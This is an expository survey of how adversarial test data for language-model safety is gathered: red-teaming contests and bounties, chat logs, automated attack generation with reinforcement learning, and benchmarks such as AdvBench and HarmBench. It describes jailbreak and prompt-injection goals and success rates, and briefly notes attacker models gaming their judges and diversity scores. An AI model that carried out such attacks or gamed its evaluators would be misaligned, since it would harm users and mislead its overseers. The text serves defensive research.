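Experts can contribute more when other material is built around what they write. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) started from expert-written queries and derived safety policies and model answers from them to test safety filters in ten African languages. For the shop, an expert could write down twenty frauds that callers attempt, and others could work out the rules and the right replies.

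### Competitions and bounties

Prizes attract people a developer would not think to hire. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents on the Arena, a contest website run by Gray Swan. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest's 44 simulated settings, each with a stated goal. In one, entrants had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

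The website hid the names of the 22 models and showed entrants each agent's response immediately. An automated judge ruled on each submission, and entrants could appeal to experts at government AI institutes. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and the organisers selected 4,700 for a benchmark.

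*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Arena contest, with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Entrants saw the agent's conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger, then wrote the hidden instructions. They could try repeatedly and choose which attempts to submit. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the action, and a language model checked whether its final reply concealed this from the user. The 271,588 attempts led to 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes.

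The contest drew hundreds of thousands of entries. The organisers kept 2,679 of the successful attacks for a benchmark but published only 95. Those 95 were among the weaker ones, since each had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but on none of the closed models. The AI companies that took part received the attacks on their own models and on open ones, while the British and American government institutes received everything. Other researchers can ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark.

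Large contests also collect many copies of the same idea. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so changing a single character made an attack count as new. One entrant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across nine models. They amount to a single idea, though a valuable one because it exposed a weakness that many models share.

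Prize rules influence what people submit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which the shortest successful prompt for each challenge won $200, and a rival could take the money by finding a shorter one. This encourages entrants to trim attacks that already work. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* broke ties by the share of submissions that succeeded, then by who finished first. An entrant competing for a high place therefore had reason to avoid risky experiments, even though failed attempts carried no direct penalty.

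Bounties run continuously and pay for individual findings. In Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, security researchers look for new ways to manipulate AI systems. Mozilla turns their findings into probes, which are automated tests that others can run. In *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, Mozilla announced a free scanner with 179 probes from the wider community and six from the bounty programme. Customers of the paid version get nearly 500 bounty probes before Mozilla makes them public.

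The six bounty findings that Mozilla has released in its free scanner are little more than 1% of the number available to paying customers, though Mozilla calls them "a meaningful portion" of its findings. It plans to add more to the free version as it discloses them. The delay gives developers time to fix the flaws, so people who rely on the free scanner mostly get attacks that developers have already had a chance to address.

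### The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark

In March 2026 the GSMA (the trade association of mobile network operators) and Zindi (a platform for data science contests) launched a competition to attack language models in African languages. It closed a month later, after 320 participants had submitted 42,329 attacks. The organisers reduced these to 4,216 tests and published them on 29 July.

Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) required unusually complete records. Each entry had to include the adversarial prompt in its original language and in English, the model's response, a risk category and the type of attack. Entrants ran the models themselves and pasted in the responses.

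meganomaly (2026), in *Final Scores Are Live*, explains on Zindi's behalf how entries dropped out:

1. The organisers removed entries with missing information, or with a language or model that the contest did not cover.
2. Software that compares meaning across languages removed repeated attacks, near-identical variants and copies of the sample entry. This eliminated thousands of prompts.
3. Several language models scored each remaining attack out of 20. They considered whether the response showed a real failure, whether the labels were right, and whether the attack was more than trivial or reflected local culture.
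4. The organisers ran the attacks again and dropped those that did not reliably produce the same harmful behaviour.

meganomaly gives no figures for the separate steps, so nobody outside can tell whether most entries failed because they were copies or because they did not work. The two explanations have different remedies. If copying was the main problem, the next contest should limit the number of entries, and if most attacks could not be reproduced, entrants need better access to the models.

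The one-in-ten figure probably understates how good the participants were. They uploaded 4,010 files, more than 12 each on average, and many were revisions of earlier ones. Someone who improved the same ten attacks over five uploads would have submitted 50 entries and had at most ten accepted. Of the 320 participants, 307 had at least one attack in the benchmark.

Allowing entrants to supply the model's response caused problems early on. Four days into the contest, *Scoring Update* (meganomaly, 2026) announced that all submissions would be rescored with stricter checks on whether responses were believable. In the comments, one entrant reported that an invented response had passed the automatic check. Another complained that attacks that really had broken a model scored zero because the prompts contained special characters. A third suggested that the organisers run every prompt themselves,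 as Gray Swan does on the Arena.

The organisers promised to rerun the attacks and have people do the final evaluation (meganomaly, 2026, *Feedback on Final Evaluation*). The later account of the results includes the reruns but mentions only language models as judges. People may have done some review, but the account doesn't show that a native speaker checked each of the 4,216 tests.

GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* includes 18 languages. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* gives a lower number because it took its figure from the benchmark's list of the most common ones. Swahili accounts for 33.4% of the tests, Hausa for 21.6%, Yoruba for 14.1% and Igbo for 9.3%, and the top eight together make up 95%. This leaves about 210 tests for the other ten languages and for prompts that mix languages, or roughly 20 each. The contest has substantially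 increased the public supply of tests in Swahili, which has about 1,400, but has provided only some starting examples in languages with about 20.

The choice of models limits what the tests can show. Entrants attacked open models built for African languages, some of them as small as InkubaLM, the model listed for Zulu and Afrikaans, which has 0.4 billion parameters. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks collected from weak models often fail on strong ones. None of the benchmark attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, whereas those that had worked on Opus succeeded against other models 44% to 81% of the time. A business that uses a small African model can use the tests unchanged. Anyone testing a leading model may find that it resists most of them, but that would be little evidence of how it handles stronger attacks in Hausa.

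*TukaBench* (2026) used paid or recruited data collectors instead of a contest for its new prompts.

The collectors wrote prompts in English. The team used GPT-5.2 to filter out those it trivially refused, and the rest were translated into seven African languages and culturally adapted. Having the same prompt in every language helps with comparisons. The contest let people start from their own language, although some may still have translated a ready-made English jailbreak.

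### Logs of ordinary use

Hired testers and contestants know they are supposed to attack a model. Chat logs record what people do for their own purposes, and these users usually get free access to a chatbot in exchange for having their conversations recorded.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without registration, to anyone who agreed to have their chats collected. Between April 2023 and May 2024 it gathered 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. The GPT-4 service closed for several months of 2023 because the budget had run out. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected a million conversations with 25 models over five months of 2023, through a free website where users could also compare models side by side.

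Nobody checks entries one by one in collections of this size. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers over WildChat. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. OpenAI's moderation tool, one of the two, flagged 6.05% of user messages, 88.5% of them for sexual content. That leaves about 0.7% of all user messages, or some 18,000, that it flagged for other kinds of toxicity.

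LMSYS-Chat-1M has a similar balance. The moderation tool flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5%, of which 33,968 involved sexual content and 863 involved self-harm. Zheng and colleagues also found many harmful conversations that the tool had missed. Moderation tools detect crude or explicit language more easily than a polite request for help with a fraud, so the low count of serious attempts may be partly because the tools miss them.

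Many of the jailbreaks in the logs are also copies. Zhao and colleagues found that users often pasted in prompts circulating online. The most frequent one, for producing erotica, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) found 728 logged conversations about fish dying from flatulence, probably all from one person.

How conversations are collected affects how much harmful material a dataset contains. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, whose chatbot required no account, but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people chose to share publicly. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people misuse chatbots in general.

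Researchers have drawn several smaller datasets from real conversations. Zheng and colleagues picked 50 jailbreak conversations from their collection to compare the safety of different models. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used queries to an open-source chatbot to show that toxicity detectors trained on earlier datasets, mostly from social media, perform poorly on chatbot conversations.

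*WildTeaming at Scale* started with the roughly two million conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The team took the single-message conversations that a moderation tool had flagged, sent the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model, and kept those that produced a harmful response. This left nearly 17,000 prompts, from less than 1% of the original conversations, and the team then extracted tactics from them. The filter removes plain requests that even this model refuses, but it also discards failed jailbreaks and every attack that spanned several messages.

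Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, examined 2.2 million conversations and concluded that jailbreaks are no more complex than ordinary chats. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak when both the user's and the model's words were toxic, regardless of the user's intent. That definition includes an exchange of crude jokes but leaves out a calmly worded request for a phishing email, so the result provides little evidence about skilled attackers. Creo and colleagues also read a sample of logs from ShareGPT and from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hackers' convention. In most of those conversations, people were asking general knowledge questions or trying out what the system could do, not attacking it.

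AI companies also build tests from their own usage logs. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use of its products and from human red-teaming.

### Yield and cost

The cost of a usable item is the average cost of an entry divided by the share of entries the organisers keep. The table shows this cost, calculated from the published pay and prize figures. It leaves out computing, staff and checking, which can cost more than the prizes.

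| Collection | Entries | Kept | Share kept | Payment per entry | Payment per kept item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | 38,961 | 38,961 | 100% | $1.50–1.90 | $1.50–1.90 |
| Arena agent contest, 2025 | 1,800,000 | 4,700 | 0.3% | $0.10 | $37 |
| Arena indirect injection contest | 271,588 | 2,679 | 1% | $0.15 | $15 |
| African contest, 2026 | 42,329 | 4,216 | 10% | $0.12 | $1.19 |

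The Anthropic row uses Mechanical Turk rates, and the African contest row uses the $5,000 in prizes listed in Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026).

The shares depend on how much each project chose to keep, so they don't rank the datasets by quality. The 2025 contest kept at most five attacks for each combination of 22 models and 44 settings, and ended up with 4,700 of a possible 4,840. With a higher cap, the organisers could have kept many more of the 62,000 successful attacks. Anthropic released nearly everything it collected, including repetitive insults and failed attacks.

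The costs are closer together when measured per successful attack. Anthropic's testers considered about 35% of their attempts successful, so each success cost $4.30 to $5.40. The two Arena contests paid about $2.80 and $4.60 per success, against newer and presumably much harder targets. Contests can pay so little per success because most entrants are unpaid.

The African contest had five prizes for teams of up to four, so at least 300 of the 320 participants received no prize money. If each of the 42,329 entries took six minutes, the most that Anthropic's crowdworkers needed for a conversation, the entries took about 4,200 hours in total. At $15 an hour, that work would have cost about $63,000, or $15 for each accepted test instead of $1.19. The six-minute assumption is rough, since revising an old entry takes less time and translating and labelling a new one takes more. But an organisation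 planning to pay for Swahili data should budget closer to $15 per accepted test, plus the cost of native-speaking reviewers.

### Gaps that remain across the routes

The cheapest way to collect data is worth choosing only if it produces the attacks a tester needs. *WildTeaming at Scale* found an average of 6.3 jailbreak tactics per prompt in its user logs, compared with 1.8 in a sample of Anthropic's crowdworker data. The comparison favours the logs, because the team had filtered them for adversarial prompts. Even so, it suggests that people who want something from a chatbot, and have seen online what works for others, use more elaborate methods than workers paid by the conversation.

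More elaborate jailbreaks are irrelevant to the risks vulnerable users face. Self-harm was among the less common topics in Anthropic's data and appeared in fewer than one in a thousand LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations. The 2025 Arena contest concentrated on leaks, forbidden content and unauthorised actions. In the African benchmark, neither self-harm nor sexual content is among the eight largest risk categories, so each makes up at most about 6% of the tests, or 260 across all 18 languages. That may be too few to fill the gaps that Onuoha and colleagues found in Hausa and Swahili.

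Contests are badly suited to collecting realistic cries for help, because they have no way to score them. Developers run their own tests, and one of Anthropic's system cards includes separate evaluations for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating. For outside researchers, the 863 conversations flagged for self-harm in LMSYS-Chat-1M may be more useful than a much larger set of contest entries, although someone with clinical training would have to review them first.

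## Generating adversarial data with models

A language model can write thousands of adversarial prompts in a day, and nobody has to write disturbing text by hand. This is attractive for the online shop, which might otherwise pay people about $15 per accepted Swahili test. But models tend to repeat themselves, so the shop could end up with thousands of variations on very few ideas.

### The general pipeline

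Most projects follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose the harm categories and contexts. The shop might list staff codes, other customers' addresses and false refunds, then combine each with several kinds of caller.
2. Have a model write one or more candidates for each combination.
3. Send the candidates to the system under test and save its responses.
4. Judge each response.
5. Remove duplicates, including prompts that differ only in a name or a sum of money.
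6. Give a sample to people who can tell whether the prompts make sense and carry the right labels.

Testing every candidate prompt on a model takes time and computing power, so some teams try to avoid it. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) sent a small batch of prompts to six small open models, then trained another model to predict, from the prompt alone, how many of the six would give a harmful answer. It kept prompts with a predicted score of five or six and sent the rest back for rewriting. The 820 prompts with the top score also worked on larger models, 82% of the time against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This kind of predictor may still reject a new type of attack that didn't work on any of the six models.

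### Prompted generation

The simplest method is to give a model written instructions, sometimes with a few examples, without training it. Perez and colleagues used this method in 2022, along with others that train the attacking model, in early work on testing one language model with another. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a procedure that a product team can adapt. A model first lists harmful topics, text formats (such as emails or speeches) and places. People shorten these lists and decide how many prompts each topic should get. The model then writes prompts for the chosen combinations of topic, format and place, and each prompt is labelled with its combination.

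Radharapu and colleagues tried this for an imaginary English-language writing tool with users around the world. Of the 3,269 prompts they generated, 41% contained the name of a listed region, compared with 1.6% of Anthropic's crowdworker attacks from 2022 and none of the prompts from an adapted version of Perez and colleagues' method. Radharapu's team chose the keywords to suit their scenario, so the comparison mainly shows that generated data can meet a specification that older datasets do not, and it isn't evidence that the prompts are better attacks. An English prompt that mentions Nairobi also does little to test a phone line that operates in Swahili.

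Radharapu and colleagues read 120 of the prompts and judged 92.5% to be of good quality. But the set was unbalanced. Five regions accounted for 53% of region mentions, and 13 of the text formats appeared in only one prompt each. Many prompts did not follow the assigned format and began with the same stock phrase. Developers can correct some of these problems by changing the lists and running the process again, which is much easier than recalling a few hundred crowdworkers.

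In *SAGE-RT*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, tried to get more depth from each topic. They had a model divide the 32 subcategories of an existing harm taxonomy into 320 narrower topics and write articles, blog posts and similar texts about them. Another model then drew prompts from these texts, which could include details missing from the taxonomy. This produced 51,000 prompts with responses.

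Kumar and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate against GPT-4o across the subcategories, but they count a subcategory as a success if a single prompt in it works. Subcategories average about 1,600 prompts, so even a 0.1% chance of success per prompt would usually be enough. The figure therefore shows that the dataset contains at least one working attack in every subcategory, but not how many.

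### Recombination and search

Models can also start from what people have already tried. *WildTeaming at Scale* recombines tactics found in user logs, so the model can produce many attacks from tactics that people invented. The range of these attacks depends on the logs and on the list of requests. Kumar and colleagues object that the requests cover only topics already in a taxonomy and leave out the smaller tasks that a topic involves.

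Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses quality-diversity search, a type of method that rewards variety. The search works like filling in a grid. For the shop, each row might be a harm, such as a false refund, and each column a style of writing. A model repeatedly alters existing prompts, and the program keeps the best one it has found for each square. Prompts compete only within a square, so a very successful prompt about refunds can't replace a weaker one about addresses. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that the method finds varied attacks, but point out that people have to specify the kinds of variety beforehand, so if the shop leaves out a row for abusive callers, the search won't add it.

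### Reinforcement learning and its central defect

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model on the results of its own attacks. The attacker writes attacks, the target responds, and a judge scores the responses. Training then adjusts the attacker to make high-scoring attacks more likely. If only success is rewarded, the attacker tends to settle on a few attacks that work, because it gets no reward for variety.

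The arithmetic of one common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), makes the problem plain. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request, each of which gets a reward *r* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The program then calculates

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes attacks with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If the four successes are near-copies of one another, each still gets +1.73. An entirely new idea that almost worked gets −0.58, the same as a hopeless one.

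### Attack Diversity Retention

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how far this narrowing goes. A program called a sentence encoder turns each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. For each harmful request *b*, Tava took the distance between every pair of attacks and calculated the mean, *d_b*. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) adds these means over all requests and compares the totals:

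ADR = (sum of *d_b* after training) / (sum of *d_b* before training).

A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept all of its original spread, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter.

Suppose an attacker writes three attacks on the shop's staff code. Before training, the distances within the three pairs are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.25. After training, all three attacks are versions of the new-cashier story, and the distances are 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11, with a mean of 0.10. Retention for this request is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40. Suppose a second request, for a customer's address, has a mean distance that stays at 0.15. Retention for the two together is (0.10 + 0.15) / (0.25 + 0.15), or about 0.63. An overall figure can therefore hide a collapse on one request when another is stable.

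Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker from Alibaba's Qwen family against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that was learning to refuse at the same time. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. To track diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 AdvBench requests held out from its training.

At the final check, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender had risen from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. By the last update, attacks had become more alike on at least 22 of the 25 requests that Tava could compare. One broad family of tactics grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end. A developer watching only the success rate would have thought the attacker was steadily improving.

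The size of the loss is uncertain. Tava ended the experiment after seeing retention fall below 0.75 in every run, and stopping at that point may exaggerate the decline. The attacks also got longer, reaching about twice their original length in two of the runs, and the encoder tends to place longer texts closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. By that measure, the attackers lost about 30% of their spread instead of nearly 40%.

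One possible cause of the narrowing is that the defender learns to refuse one attack after another, which might leave the attacker with fewer that work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by repeating the training with a defender that never changed. Narrowing came sooner with the fixed defender. After 12 updates, retention was 0.50, compared with 0.89 when the defender was also learning. After 24 updates, the two figures were close, at 0.52 and 0.55. Making the attacker's updates smaller kept retention at 0.71, but that attacker also succeeded less often.

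Tava attributes the narrowing to the success-only reward. In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than the full set of attacks was. New attacks that closely resembled a previous success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other new attacks. These results are consistent with how the reward is calculated, but the explanation remains unproven because Tava ran each condition only once and never changed the reward itself.

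The follow-up also shows a weakness in removing duplicates by their wording. Late in training, more than 80% of the attacks from the attacker paired with a learning defender began with the same four words. Yet a measure based on shared three-word sequences showed no drop comparable to ADR's. A filter for copied text could therefore let through thousands of attacks built on one idea, and public benchmarks have the same problem.

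### Rewarding variety

Adding randomness to the attacker's choice of words is not enough to make its attacks diverse. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) had reported the collapse that Tava set out to reproduce, in which the attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches even though its reward included the quality of its prompts as well as success. They tried two existing methods for keeping word choice unpredictable. One slightly improved diversity but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant approach in place. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, but did not test this.

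Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, had already tried something similar. They gave the attacker thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success, and rewarded it for staying close to a varied set of example attacks. In another version, the attacker made several attempts in a row and received a larger reward when a new attempt differed from its earlier ones. The table compares how well these methods got GPT-4 Turbo to produce unsafe text. The reinforcement learning figures are averages of three training runs.

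| Method | Attack success rate | Average distance between attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 |
| Added "curiosity" reward, from earlier work | 69% | 0.08 |
| Varied goals and example attacks | 89% | 0.11 |
| The same, plus a reward for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 |
| The same, but comparing style only | 79% | 0.14 |

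The attacker trained only for success kept about 8% of the spread of the prompted model it started from. Adding the reward for differing from earlier attempts raised this to about 63% and lowered the success rate by only ten percentage points. The 63% happens to match Tava's result for success-only training, but the two studies used different models, tasks and ways of averaging, so each study's figures can only be used to compare the methods within it.

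The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the success rates in the table come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags unsafe text of any kind. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the target had done what the assigned goal asked, the success rate fell from 86% to 3%. The attacker's prompts mostly elicited text that the tool would flag, regardless of the assigned goal. If each attack were labelled with its assigned goal and used as data, most of the labels would be wrong.

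The method worked better for indirect prompt injection, where the goal's own test was the only measure of success. The attacker with the reward for new attempts succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting alone, and its attacks were almost as varied (a distance of 0.20, compared with 0.23). Without that reward, an attacker given varied goals succeeded 32% of the time, with a distance of 0.21. A large supply of specific goals, each with a matching test, may therefore matter as much as the reward for novelty.

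Attacker models can also exploit a measure of diversity. Beutel and colleagues found that their model could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. When they read the attacks from the curiosity method, they thought the attacks looked fairly uniform, despite a better diversity score than the success-only attacks. The human check at the end of the pipeline is necessary even when the diversity score is good.

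### Refusals, seeds and judges

Safety training can make a model refuse to write attacks, so Beutel and colleagues used an attack model without it. Kumar and colleagues tried two models advertised as uncensored, and both still refused many tasks. Diao, Mou and colleagues picked an attack model partly for its weaker safety training. AI companies have an advantage because they can use internal versions of their models that were never trained to refuse. Outsiders have to find a model that will write attacks, and a provider's terms may restrict what they can do with its output.

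Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it good at finding weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several models whose safety training had been undone. In single-message attacks on GPT-4.1, one of these, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded on 14% of AdvBench requests, while a Qwen model of similar size that they had trained to attack succeeded on 72.5%. They limit this conclusion to relatively small models, so a much stronger uncensored model might do better without special training.

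Even a willing and capable attacker model may still reproduce the gaps in its starting material. Tava took harmful requests from AdvBench, as did Bullwinkel and colleagues, while Beutel and colleagues took theirs from older Anthropic data. Diao, Mou and colleagues found that prompts from several automated methods stayed close in meaning to their seeds, the existing examples from which the methods had started. *AutoRed* uses no seed prompts and gives the model short descriptions of different people so that it writes from many points of view. But language models wrote these descriptions from web text, so people with little presence on the web could be missing from them too.

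Training also rewards the attacker for exploiting the judge's mistakes, and Beutel and colleagues warn that it may find weaknesses in the judge instead of the target. Using a judge to select prompts carries a milder form of the same risk. Diao, Mou and colleagues used one classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, for both filtering and final scoring, so prompts that fooled it could survive the filtering and then raise the score. A DeepSeek model recognised only 7.8% of their hardest prompts as risky, compared with over 99% for a set written by people. The prompts may hide their purpose well, or many may not be very harmful. As a precaution, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge and measured the results with a different classifier.

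### Using generated data to train chatbots

Repetitive prompts waste time in testing, and in training they can leave a model with defences against only one kind of attack. In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a target in turn for three rounds. Both began as versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the team used the attacker's output to build 125,000 prompt-response records, then selected 2,000 pairs of safe and unsafe responses from them to train the target.

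On 2,000 held-out test prompts, attack success against the target fell from 62.2% to 7.0%. It also fell on two outside datasets, from 24.9% to 5.1% and from 20.4% to 2.5%. The target remained about as useful, scoring 13.3 on Arena Hard, a test of general ability, compared with 13.4 for a model trained without the safety data.

The attackers kept improving too. The table shows how often each version of the attacker succeeded against each version of the target.

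| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The final target resisted the original attacker almost completely, but the newest attacker, whose attacks were not used to train the target, still succeeded 74% of the time. Generated data protected the model well against attacks like those in its training data, but much less against an attacker that had adapted to it. Meta's safety-trained Llama 3 of the same size, which had undergone extensive human red teaming, did slightly better than the final target on all three test sets.

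*SEAS* mixed the 2,000 safety pairs with 7,000 general ones in the first round and 14,000 in each later round, to preserve the model's usefulness. It did not test different mixes with everything else held constant, so its results don't show which proportion is best.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same defender against either a 7-billion-parameter attacker or a 14-billion-parameter one. With the larger attacker, harmful responses to adversarial prompts fell from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench. However, the defender also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless look-alike prompts, 88.8%, down from 95.6%. It remained weak against DAN, a set of jailbreaks in a different style from the attacker's. These jailbreaks succeeded 24.0% of the time, compared with 39.3% before any of this training, whereas the success rate of attacks on WildGuardTest fell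 from 23.7% to 1.7%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of training attacks explains the difference, but they did not test this by training a defender on more varied attacks.

### Anthropic's synthetic training data

The best evidence that synthetic data can work in a real product comes from Anthropic's classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden subjects and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote queries on all these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed accidental refusals. The team then translated, reworded and disguised the examples to produce more,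 had a model generate further attacks, and added harmless material from outside contractors.

This process lets Anthropic respond to a new danger by changing the list and generating new data. An early prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The team then expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the blocking thresholds and increased the variety of the data. An improved version for the same weapons risks refused about 1.7%. Because the team changed several things at once, the drop can't be attributed to the data alone.

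Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on larger subsets of the data detected more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. In a separate experiment, performance generally improved as they increased the number of ways they transformed each example. In a test on chemical weapons, the chatbot with the resulting classifiers blocked 95% of machine-made jailbreaks, including types that the training data did not contain, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone.

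More data does not help every kind of classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a newer system, also trained on synthetic data. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity while it is writing. The team trained the probe on about a quarter of the available conversations and found that adding more did not improve it. Sharma and colleagues had used much larger classifiers, which may have more capacity to learn from extra examples. Before buying or generating more data, a developer would do well to train on a quarter and then half of the existing set to see whether the results are still improving.

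The newer system refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, human testers found one serious vulnerability in it, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found five in an intermediate version in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time. The results are good evidence of strong protection, but the apparent improvement over the intermediate version could easily be luck.

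Some of the progress since 2025 came from better design instead of better data. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks of the question and the answer with a classifier that checks both together. This halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. The team used the same training method and no special examples for the new task.

The team still needed human data to check the system. It used WildChat conversations to set the blocking thresholds and about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers to compare classifiers. For future versions, Cunningham and colleagues suggest improving the training data with automated red teaming and adding examples that look more like real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also proposes targeted examples close to the line between permitted and forbidden content.

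## How closely test prompts resemble real attacks

Making test prompts look more like real traffic improves a dataset in only one respect. Three properties are easy to confuse:

- Realism: the items look like what attackers send.
- Diversity: the items differ from one another.
- Coverage: the items reach the failures that matter to whoever runs the test.

A dataset can have realism, diversity or coverage without the other two. WildChat's logs are realistic because they come from actual users, but many of the jailbreaks in them are copies, and most of what OpenAI's moderation tool flagged was sexual. GSM8K, a collection of mathematics problems, is highly diverse, but no attacker would send its questions and a chatbot does no harm by answering them. The online shop would get only coverage if it listed every fraud it fears and had a program restate each one in fifty nearly identical sentences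 that sound unlike its real callers.

Realistic data also tend to contain few harmful items. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) tests a safety filter on 2,853 human-labelled prompts from ToxicChat, only 362 of them harmful. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) uses a collection of the 666 jailbreaks found among 6,387 prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sources. These are real prompts, but people wrote and shared them between December 2022 and May 2023, for the chatbots of the time.

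### The origins of AdvBench and HarmBench

Andy Zou and colleagues built AdvBench for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced an automated attack. They needed requests that models refuse when asked directly, so that they could credit any harmful answer to the attack. They wrote 50 requests by hand, then repeatedly showed a random five of them to a language model without safety training and had it write ten more. Souly, Lu and colleagues found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. Using the same 50 requests as the source of examples for every batch probably explains much of the repetition in AdvBench.

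Souly and colleagues found other faults in the datasets of that period. One prompt from another collection asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. Another asks about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily discussed them.

*HarmBench* (2024) was a more careful effort. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, wrote requests by hand using the summary, and went through them several times to remove or change any that many people might make for innocent reasons. Of the 510 requests, which cover seven categories of harm, 200 are "standard" requests modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 110 come with an image, and 100 are "contextual", meaning they come with background material. In one contextual example, the model gets a profile of a voter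 and has to write her a personal email containing a false claim about an election.

The contextual requests are more realistic, and complying with them is a more serious failure because a search engine can't easily provide the same help. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 random requests from each of several datasets, and found them for half of the AdvBench requests and none of HarmBench's contextual ones. Models also complied with contextual requests more often. When Mazeika and colleagues sent the requests without any disguise, the models they tested complied with an average of 24% of the standard requests and 46% of the contextual ones. For an early version of GPT-4, the figures were 10% and 52%. The two sets contain different requests, so realism may not account for the whole gap, but a developer who tested GPT-4 only with standard requests would have badly underestimated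 how often it complied with harmful ones.

The 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a dataset by Souly and colleagues, ask for information that a person with internet access could find and write up within an hour. This limit makes answers easy to grade and keeps published answers from spreading dangerous knowledge, but it excludes the requests where a model could help an attacker most.

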